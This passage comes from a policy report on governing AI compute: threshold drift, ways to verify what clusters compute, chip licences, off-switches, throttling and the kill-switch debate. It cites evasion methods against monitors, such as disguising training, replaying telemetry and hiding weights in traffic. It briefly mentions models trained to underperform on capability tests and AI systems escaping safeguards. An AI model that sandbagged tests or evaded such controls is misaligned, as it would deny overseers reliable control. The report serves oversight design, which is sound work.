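In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also involved Epoch AI, estimated roughly sixfold. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but they show how quickly a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. The table starts with a model that needs exactly 10²⁶ FLOP and gives the compute needed to match its performance later.

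| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A developer could match the original model with a tenth of the compute after about 25 months if the yearly gain is threefold, or about 15 months if it is sixfold. The new model would be at the EU threshold and far below the Californian one. If lawmakers chose 10²⁶ because they thought a model trained with that much compute would be capable enough to be dangerous, they would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability.

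The largest training runs also grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If lawmakers set a threshold at the size of the largest run, at that pace the largest run two years later would be about 20 times that size, and many less advanced models would have crossed the threshold too. A regulator with few staff would want to raise the threshold to avoid wasting time on those models. OpenAI's estimated fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days at 40% utilisation, if used for nothing else.

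There are good reasons to raise or lower a threshold, depending on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. They also suggest reviewing it twice a year or keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. A moving threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it would stop covering older models that are still as capable as before. It would also depend on accurate reporting of the compute used in the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

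### The case for a threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" (quoted by Slaughter and May) but considers it the best measure available for now. Supporters of thresholds see them as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, without deciding whether they are dangerous. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also exempts almost all small companies and university laboratories, which cannot afford runs of this size.

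The reply is convincing about models that a threshold catches unnecessarily. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, in the EU, a developer whose model is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. Catching such a model by mistake then leads to some paperwork and a delay.

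The case for using a compute threshold as a filter is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below it, because nobody looks again at a model the filter has let through. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than training compute, but the Commission still has to find out that the model exists and is unusually capable. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

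## Checking what a cluster is computing

Compute reports and customer records depend on what companies say about themselves. To test a claim such as "these chips only answered customers' questions last month", an outsider needs evidence from the cluster. Inspectors could read the code, data and model, but developers guard these as trade secrets, and a state would be unlikely to show them to a rival.

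*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into two tasks. An inspector has to confirm that the declared work took place as described, and that the cluster did no other work. Most kinds of evidence help much more with one task than with the other.

### Billing records

A cloud provider's billing records show how much computing a customer could have done, but not whether it trained a model or ran a finished one. Providers also record how the chips are networked and how much power and bandwidth they use, which helps them improve their service and detect fraud. A regulator could use these records without new equipment, and the customer would reveal nothing that the provider does not already know.

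The size of a job is a poor clue to its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that jobs from many customers may belong to one actor, who can run them at the same time or one after another. A company that runs its own data centre does not bill itself, so an inspector would have to rely on internal logs that the company could edit.

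### Power draw

An electricity meter can measure a whole site's power use without access to its servers. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average. An inspector can use such readings to estimate roughly how much computing a site did, while the operator reveals only its electricity use. But a climate simulation can keep chips just as busy as AI training, so the inspector cannot use the readings to tell which of the two a site ran.

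The power draw of a single chip is more informative, because training repeats the same steps. In each step, a forward pass processes some data, a backward pass computes how to adjust the model's weights, and an update changes them. During the update the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw briefly falls. Inference has only the forward pass, so it doesn't produce this drop.

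Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, taking 10 million readings a second, while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did one of 25 other things, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. Their classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not among the examples it learned from.

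To simulate a dishonest operator, they then made 680 more recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, to see how it would handle an unfamiliar one. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the brief fall in power raised detection under the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but the rule was tailored to that disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the method would cope with a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would mean a long delay in a large run.

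The experiment is a long way from a working inspection system. It used one chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters. The inference recordings covered only the processing of a prompt, not the word-by-word writing of an answer, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, so slower training would need longer recordings. An operator would not have to reveal its code or data, but it would have to let inspectors attach probes and probably watch them constantly.

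### Network traffic

Inspectors could also monitor the data moving through a cluster with network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Taps between chips would show how the chips work together, but according to Baker and colleagues, proving from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload is an unsolved problem. It would be easier to use taps at the entrance to a data centre to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

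Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out a detailed design for taps of this second kind. It depends on hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of data. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The design works as follows:

1. Every connection between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
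2. The gateway rewrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends the hash to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching contents to a secure facility.
5. The facility checks that the contents match the hashes, then runs the declared model on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the recorded outputs.

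The inspector receives only hashes and the result of the check. The operator can confirm this with an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that gives it a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so neither side has to trust a processor the other built.

The number of checks an inspector needs does not depend on the amount of traffic, just as in an audit of chips it does not depend on the number of chips. If the operator has falsified 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Leaks that use a smaller share of the traffic are harder to catch. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Over a fully used connection of 100 gigabits a second, an operator could smuggle it out in two days by hiding it in 0.1% of the traffic, or in under three weeks by hiding it in 0.01%. In the slower case, 3,200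 checks would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the leak, assuming records of similar size, and the inspector would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance.

Step 5 is also harder than it sounds, because a model can give slightly different outputs to the same input, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to other researchers. They also assume that guards or cameras would prevent anyone from removing a hard disk from the site or installing a hidden radio link. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper describes only a design, with no test of working hardware.

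### The chip's own performance counters

AI chips also have built-in monitoring. Nvidia's management software reports each chip's power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic with the rest of the server. These readings include nothing from the model or its training data, so the operator reveals little by sharing them.

Classifiers using similar readings from an MIT supercomputer had already recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody was trying to evade detection in that work, and in April 2026 Ansari noted that systematic tests against deliberate evasion were still lacking. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine signals once a second throughout 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, in hardware ranging from a single laptop chip to data-centre servers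 with eight GPUs. In 421 of the runs, they disguised training as something else.

Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over the whole collection. They developed it in five rounds, each time inventing new disguises and then retraining the classifier to recognise them, and ended with 20 families of disguises. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they repeatedly trained it without one family and tested it on that family. It averaged 95.2% accuracy on disguises designed without access to the classifier, and detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips at once.

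In the last round the evader could study the classifier itself. At first, some of these attacks escaped detection 94% of the time. After training on other attacks of this type, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of those it had not seen. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret, which would be difficult if the evader were a foreign state and impossible under a treaty that required both sides to agree on the method.

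A company that fools the current classifier still risks being caught later, because inspectors can store the readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests running each improved classifier on old records.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the physics of computing gives the inspector an advantage. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computing as inference on the same number, and therefore about three times as much energy. An evader can spread the energy over a longer time but cannot avoid using it. This is a good reason to expect that disguising training would make it less efficient, but energy use alone cannot show whether a chip is training. A chip that answers three times as many questions also uses about three times as much energy, so an inspector would also need to know how many tokens the chip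 had processed.

False alarms matter more in a large cluster. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that were not training. At that rate, a single check of 100,000 chips doing only inference would flag about 3,000 of them. An inspector could still recognise a training run that used the whole cluster, because the classifier would flag nearly every chip. A hidden run on 2,000 chips would be much harder to pick out. Repeated checks would help only if the false alarms were random, but the classifier may mislabel some kinds of non-training work every time.

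A more direct sign of training is that the weights in the chip's memory keep changing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing a way to monitor this would take less than three years. It describes the number format as a poor clue, because developers also use low-precision arithmetic for training.

The most serious weakness of counter readings is that the software on the server delivers them. An owner who controls that software can invent readings, or record them during a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if such tampering is impossible. A cloud provider watching a tenant can meet that condition, because the tenant does not control the underlying machine. For a regulator to meet it when watching an owner, the chip would have to protect the readings from alteration, sign them to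 prevent replay, and prove that the monitoring program was the approved one. An external power probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector.

### Attestation

Attestation is a way for a chip to sign a statement about its identity or the software it runs. An inspector could use the H100's existing security features as follows:

1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip. It keeps a record of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature but not to forge it.
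2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. This step is called secure boot.
3. The system records hashes of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key, which the permanent keys vouch for, signs the hashes of any code and data loaded later.
4. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the operator cannot present an old report.
5. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a report and signs it.
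6. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the number is the right one, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

A valid attestation report shows that a particular chip loaded particular software, but not that the work was permitted, because an approved training program can also train a dangerous model. To judge the work, an auditor needs the code and data themselves, not just their hashes. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing systems that use attestation to create a credible record of how a model was trained.

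A developer that does not want to hand over these details could let a program check them inside the protected part of the computer and issue a certificate showing only that the work had passed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how detailed statements from many chips could be combined into a single claim, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number.

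Attestation gives inspectors no information about a chip that sends no report. An operator could report one job truthfully in the morning, then run different software in the afternoon without reporting it. Inspectors would need a list of all the chips and regular reports from each, and would have to ask about any gaps. Large training runs are a further difficulty because they use thousands of servers. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's system could protect work within one server but not across several as of April 2025.

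Researchers have also found weaknesses in attestation when the attester has physical access to the hardware. A signed report is therefore stronger evidence about a tenant in someone else's data centre than about an owner with unsupervised access to the chips. Petrie and Aarne think attestation may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break into its chips. Between rival states, they would add tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence work.

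### Re-running samples of a training run

The most direct test of a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Repeating all of it would be very expensive and would not give the same model. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, training starts from random weights, so two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights that are equally valid. But a few training steps give almost the same result if the inspector starts from the same weights and uses the same data in the same order. Small differences remain because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

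Petrie and Aarne describe a check that builds on earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. The hardware takes snapshots of the chips' memory at random times and securely stores a hash of each one, while the developer keeps the full snapshots. During an audit, the developer supplies the snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the model got from one to the next. The auditor re-runs some of the steps and compares the results. To keep the model secret, they could do this in a small data centre that both sides trust.

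In the hypothetical run of 100,000 chips for 29 days, if the cluster spent 5% of its time on undeclared work, 60 random snapshots would have a 95% chance of catching at least one moment of it, by the same arithmetic as in an audit of missing chips. Re-running one minute of training after each snapshot would take 100,000 chip-hours, or about four days on 1,000 chips, which is less than 0.2% of the original computing. With 16 terabytes for each snapshot and a second snapshot at the end of each minute, the developer would have to store about 2 petabytes, which is manageable for a company of that size.

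The comparison has to allow for rounding differences. If the auditor accepts only tiny differences, honest developers will fail, especially when the smaller cluster does the sums in a different order, but accepting larger ones may let a developer pass off a false record. A developer might also design code or data specifically to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop tests for this.

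A successful re-run also reveals little about work the developer never declared. To detect such work, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the computing needed for all the declared jobs with the total the cluster performed, estimated from power meters or other sensors. Suppose the sensors show that the chips were busy for 70 million chip-hours, but the re-run segments suggest that the declared job needed only 56 million. At 40% utilisation, the unexplained 14 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

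The operator could say its software was inefficient. To test this claim, inspectors would need a good estimate of how efficiently the cluster could have done the work, and producing one is another unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect that operators could get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until research has advanced much further. Whistleblowers and staff interviews need far less preparation, but they work only if someone is willing to talk or fails to lie convincingly.

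### Counting operations on the chip

Compute metering would replace estimates with a count made inside the chip. The chip would record its operations, or something closely related such as clock cycles, and sign the total with its secret key. An inspector could then compare the count with the developer's reported figure without seeing the model.

The H100 has counters for operations, instructions and memory use, which engineers designed for finding faults. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest operator because firmware can access them. Reading detailed counters can also slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring method based on Nvidia's profiling tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

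Even with an accurate count of the computing done by every chip, an inspector could not tell how much went into a particular model, because the cluster's total would include unrelated jobs. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching the count to the data, so that whenever a chip sends a result to another chip, it also sends a record of the computing that went into it.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The true total is 3,000, but if chip A added chip B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. To avoid this, each chip keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and replaces an entry when a newer figure for that chip arrives.

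| Event | Single running total | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A records 2,000 | A records A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B records 3,000 | B records A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A records 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A records A: 2,000; B: 1,000; total 3,000 |

For a cluster of a million chips, the full list of entries would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the data the chips normally exchange. At the start of a job, each chip would switch off and on again to clear its memory and would start its count at zero.

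A developer could exploit this reset by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster and loading the model as if it were ordinary data, with no record of the computation already done. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and approve its hash, or the system could accept only data whose hash someone had registered months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait before reusing the result, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The system could let in small amounts of unexplained data, as long as it recorded the total.

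The final count covers all the work that could have influenced the model. It leaves out work whose results never reached the model, such as failed attempts to produce synthetic training data, so it may not exactly match a legal definition of training compute. The design also needs a guarantee processor, a separate monitoring processor through which all the chip's data passes. As well as counting, this processor could also stop the chip when a run reached its limit.

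## Limits built into the chip

A limit built into the chip takes effect automatically, whereas audits, classifiers and meters produce evidence that officials then have to act on. The chip slows down or stops when its permission expires, or it exchanges data at full speed with no more than a set number of other chips. Such limits would matter most for smuggled chips, whose holders are usually beyond the reach of fines and inspectors.

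Chip companies have already sold products with related functions. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) notes that some firms sell operating licences that let the seller deactivate certain chip features remotely. But companies do not usually design such functions to withstand an owner who has a laboratory and a strong motive to bypass them.

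### Offline licences

An offline licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs in order to keep running at full speed. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that needs no new hardware:

1. The owner reads the identity number of each chip and sends it to the regulator with an application. An email is enough, so the chip does not have to be online.
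2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with its private key.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
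4. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks in its memory for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute anything until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week. An owner could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, but switching the chip off would forfeit the rest of the current one.

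Petrie argues that the chip's manufacturer should not issue the licences, because it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity, though it could still run the servers that deliver them. He does not say which body should issue them instead. Anyone who stole the signing key could write unlimited licences, so he suggests that each licence require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group.

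The owner's easiest way to cheat would be to reuse a licence. The chip therefore needs a record of used licences that cannot be erased. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an attacker can restore an earlier copy of its contents. One-way fuses inside the chip are safer, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years, so each licence would have to last longer.

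Owners could also save up licences and keep using their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could grant new licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip that it had used its earlier ones.

Petrie's paper describes a design but reports no trial on a real chip. He estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary firmware protection, but it doesn't specify how much secure memory the chip has left.

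### Off-switches spread across the chip

Firmware licences depend on checks in a few places. An attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at the right moment may be able to skip one of them and run altered firmware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks.

Each block controls a simple function the chip needs to work, such as sending data left or right. When the chip starts up, the block permits no operations, so the function does not work. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator returns a signed licence valid only for that number. Once the block has checked the signature, it permits a limited number of operations and then disables the function again.

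The chip therefore stops when nobody renews its permission. This works even for a smuggled chip in a shielded room, which an "off" signal would never reach.

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. A compact version takes about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate this comes to 36,000. Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. The total for 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

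An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would increase the transistor count by about 0.5%. This estimate excludes the circuits that would carry random numbers and licences between the blocks and the owner.

An attacker could try to rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and joins individual circuits. But the features of a modern AI chip are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and the attacker would have to alter thousands of blocks on every chip without breaking nearby functions. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal.

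If all the blocks used the same signature method, a mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer could defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography. That block would store 10,000 secret bits, the regulator would keep a copy, and each licence would have to contain 50 of the bits, chosen at random.

After 100 licences, or about five years of use, an attacker who had kept them all would know up to half of the bits. Forging the next licence would mean guessing about 25 unknown bits, which would take around 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block waited one second between attempts.

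If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed a new licence daily, the regulator would have to sign 10 billion licences a day, or about 116,000 a second. Computers can do this, but the signing keys would have to be in constant use on fast servers, where they are harder to protect than in a vault. Petrie reports no test chip or simulation of his proposed design.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

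Offline licences and off-switches control whether a chip runs, and a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would also control what it runs. The chip, its memory and a guarantee processor would share a secure enclosure, and the guarantee processor would apply agreed rules to everything entering or leaving the chip. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main studies of the idea.

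The power to set the rules could belong to different parties. If it belonged to the owner, the device would let a company make a promise that outsiders could check. It could also belong to a regulator or to a group of states acting together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives several examples of possible rules:

- The chip runs large computations only with a current licence, and small ones freely.
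- A large training run must include regular tests of the model's capabilities, and the chip refuses to continue if the model exceeds an agreed score.
- A model's weights can leave the device only in encrypted form, and only other approved devices can decrypt them.

With the last rule, a developer could let another country run its model privately without giving that country the means to copy it or remove its safeguards. The testing rule is less secure because a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests. Detecting such training without exposing the developer's secrets is an open problem.

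The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip until the owner installed it. The updates would fix security flaws and add new rules.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper-evident seals are enough to support a claim about past work. A promise about future work needs a stronger enclosure, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal and keep using the chip. The enclosure would have to detect the intrusion, erase the secret keys and disable the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

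A destructive response could ruin an expensive chip after a false alarm, and it would make servers harder for technicians to repair. The designers would keep the trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. They also want the equipment to fit existing racks and cooling systems. They would regard an extra cost of roughly 1 to 2% as a significant burden in ordinary use, but might accept about 5% to satisfy regulation.

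Development of flexHEG has not gone far. According to the forecasting newsletter article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, researchers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding that month. The article found no active flexHEG projects in early 2026. It names two start-ups working on parts of the problem: Tamper Sec, which is developing physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil, which is developing hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.

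### Limits on how many chips work together

Some proposals would leave each chip running but restrict large-scale training. One is the fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which would make it possible to limit how many can join a cluster. Encryption would also protect the model's weights from anyone tapping the cables.

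If an exporter sold H100s in fixed sets of 256, one set at 40% utilisation would take about three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and 31 years to perform 10²⁶. It could still run many finished models for customers, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one. CNAS therefore sees fixed sets as a way to keep selling fast chips to buyers whom the United States only partly trusts. The exporter could change the limit as training methods changed.

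A buyer with 400 sets would own more than 100,000 chips and might try to combine them over each set's slower external connections. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, a full exchange of updates could involve about 2 terabytes of data, which would take 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. A normal training step takes seconds. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, as start-ups have done when training smaller models across continents. A fixed set would therefore slow large-scale training, though less so as these methods improved. The sets could also work separately on jobs that need little communication, such as generating synthetic training data.

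*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining fixed sets with offline licences and FLOP caps to create a "pause button" for training runs above a compute threshold. One of the authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The paper acknowledges that the hardware changes are not ready for deployment.

### Slowing a chip down

A regulator that is unsure how serious a threat is might want a milder measure than a shutdown. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to slow AI work by restricting how a chip handles data. The methods are intended for use against both people who misuse the chip and AI systems that have escaped their software safeguards.

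The Princeton engineers simulated Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, running language models in two phases: reading a prompt, when the chip handles many words at once, and writing the answer, when it produces one word at a time. Three of their limits act on the cache, a fast store of recently used data, by making it smaller, making it slower to respond, or restricting how much data it can send. The fourth restricts how many requests a smaller local memory can serve at once. The table gives the loss of speed when they cut each resource to an eighth, or made the cache's delay eight times as long.

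| What the chip restricts | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache response delay | 3% | 80% |
| Data sent by the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to local memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. No single limit greatly slowed both phases, so a regulator would need at least two limits to slow a whole chatbot. Ma and Forzani also ran six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, and the limits generally slowed them much less. The main exception was a physics simulation that relied heavily on local memory. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's processing cores slowed nearly everything.

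Each limit would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible addition to a GPU. The slowest limit took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect when the model was reading a prompt. The paper converts this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is less than 60 microseconds. Either delay is short enough for the purpose.

These results show that the idea could work in a simulated chip running inference. The engineers did not build the chip or simulate training. They also assumed that nobody could alter the hardware, and did not say who would send the command to slow down or what would justify it. An owner could offset an 80% loss by using five times as many chips, so throttling would limit a large operator only if it applied to most of that operator's chips.

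### How long deployment would take

The development estimate that Ansari cites comes from Aarne and colleagues' *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024). It is how long leading chip companies would need to make a built-in security module adequately resistant to tampering. Newer estimates differ in what they cover.

| Source | Mechanism | Development | Replacement of older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
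| Petrie, 2024 | Offline licences in firmware | Up to 1 year | Not needed if owners install the update | About 1 year |
| CNAS, 2024, with Ansari's figure for deployment | Hardened security module | 1.5–4 years | About 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | FlexHEG built into the chip | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, counting from early 2026 | Fully tamper-proof mechanism | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

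Protection against states is estimated to take the longest. The newsletter article takes a figure of 4 to 8 years from the full CNAS report and subtracts about a year for recent progress, an adjustment it describes as very uncertain. It also estimates that tamper-evident equipment fitted to existing servers could be in wide use after 3 to 8 years.

On Petrie and Aarne's timeline, if a manufacturer started serious work in January 2027, chips with flexHEGs would replace other chips in leading AI development between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. They had hoped the technology would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. The 2027 date is no longer realistic because the work has stalled.

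Manufacturers have little commercial reason to build limits into their chips. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department give them a reason by promising easier access to export markets for chips with specified security features. BIS eased H200 sales to China in January 2026 without making any built-in limit a condition of the licence.

### Chips already installed

No one can add new circuits to a finished chip, so off-switches and integrated guarantee processors could be built only into future chips. Older chips can receive new firmware, but the owner has to install it. A chip with the old firmware will keep working without a licence, and its owner can keep it off the internet. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update, or that owners who refused could lose their warranty or favourable treatment in later export applications. Those penalties would not deter smugglers, who have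 no warranty and do not apply for export licences.

Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to add hardware to existing servers. A guarantee processor could go into a spare expansion slot, or a modified network card could replace the original and check data passing between servers. Companies other than Nvidia might be able to make such a card. Technicians could also fit an enclosure around existing equipment. All these additions are easier to remove than a circuit inside the chip, and someone could divert a server before they were installed.

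Older chips will make up a smaller share of world computing capacity as it grows, but their absolute capacity will hardly fall. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, only 0.5% of that stock, can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. If better algorithms continue to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, the same chips will also be able to train more capable models.

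The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that unless every chip covered by the export rules carries the mechanism, there is "no protection at all", because an adversary will choose the easiest route to the compute it needs. His argument is persuasive if the aim is to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of AI capability, particularly as China is developing its own chips. It is less persuasive for governing the most advanced models, since older chips gradually become uncompetitive for training them.

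### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025, while some American policymakers were calling for built-in controls, Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches. It argued that a hardware switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and that attackers would eventually find it. It rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function because the phone's owner chooses whether to use that function.

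Nvidia's statement also cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a call. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but block the government's access. The chip sold poorly and the government abandoned the plan. CNAS, which supports hardware mechanisms, treats the Clipper chip as an example of what to avoid.

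Nvidia's comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. Clipper gave officials access to private conversations, whereas the issuer of an offline licence does not need to see the customer's data. But Clipper's history supports Nvidia's broader point that a government can deploy a security mechanism with a serious flaw.

If an attacker destroyed all the keys used to sign licences, every chip that depended on them would stop when its current licence ran out, even if the attacker never broke into a chip. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backup keys in several countries or regions and using different keys for different batches of chips. If the network failed, regulators could send licences by satellite or have someone carry them on a storage device.

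Longer licences would allow more time to recover from an attack but would weaken the control. With a 30-day licence, the owner of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before needing to renew it. A three-day licence would stop the run at about 10²⁵ FLOP, but an outage of the same length could also stop every honest customer's chips. Fixed sets avoid much of this danger because the chips do not need regular permission to keep working.

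Rohlf is more concerned about software flaws. He compares licensing to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, and argues that the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect, because one general flaw could unlock every chip cheaply. The flaw would be difficult to fix on chips that an adversary held. Compulsory updates would help in part, because a chip that missed one would stop working, but not once an attacker had used the flaw to switch off the update requirement.

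#### Foreign buyers and open designs

A chip can arouse distrust even when its maker denies that it contains a backdoor or a kill switch, as Nvidia did when China questioned it over the H20. A chip with a publicly announced off-switch under American control would be much harder to sell in China. Other countries might also hesitate to run hospitals or government services on hardware that a foreign official could shut down.

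Supporters reply that the design can be open. Under the flexHEG proposal, anyone could inspect the guarantee processor's plans and code, and interested states could monitor its production. Buyers would also need evidence that their chips matched the plans. Petrie recommends taking apart and photographing a random sample to look for hidden circuits. However, the AI chip beside the guarantee processor would probably remain a trade secret, so an open design would remove only some of the reasons for suspicion.

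Some buyers may accept the control if the alternative is no chips. CNAS suggests that BIS could normally approve sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling if the chips had suitable mechanisms, and normally refuse them otherwise. This would benefit a buyer in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, but it would do little to persuade China to rely on American hardware for its most important work.

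#### Who holds the keys

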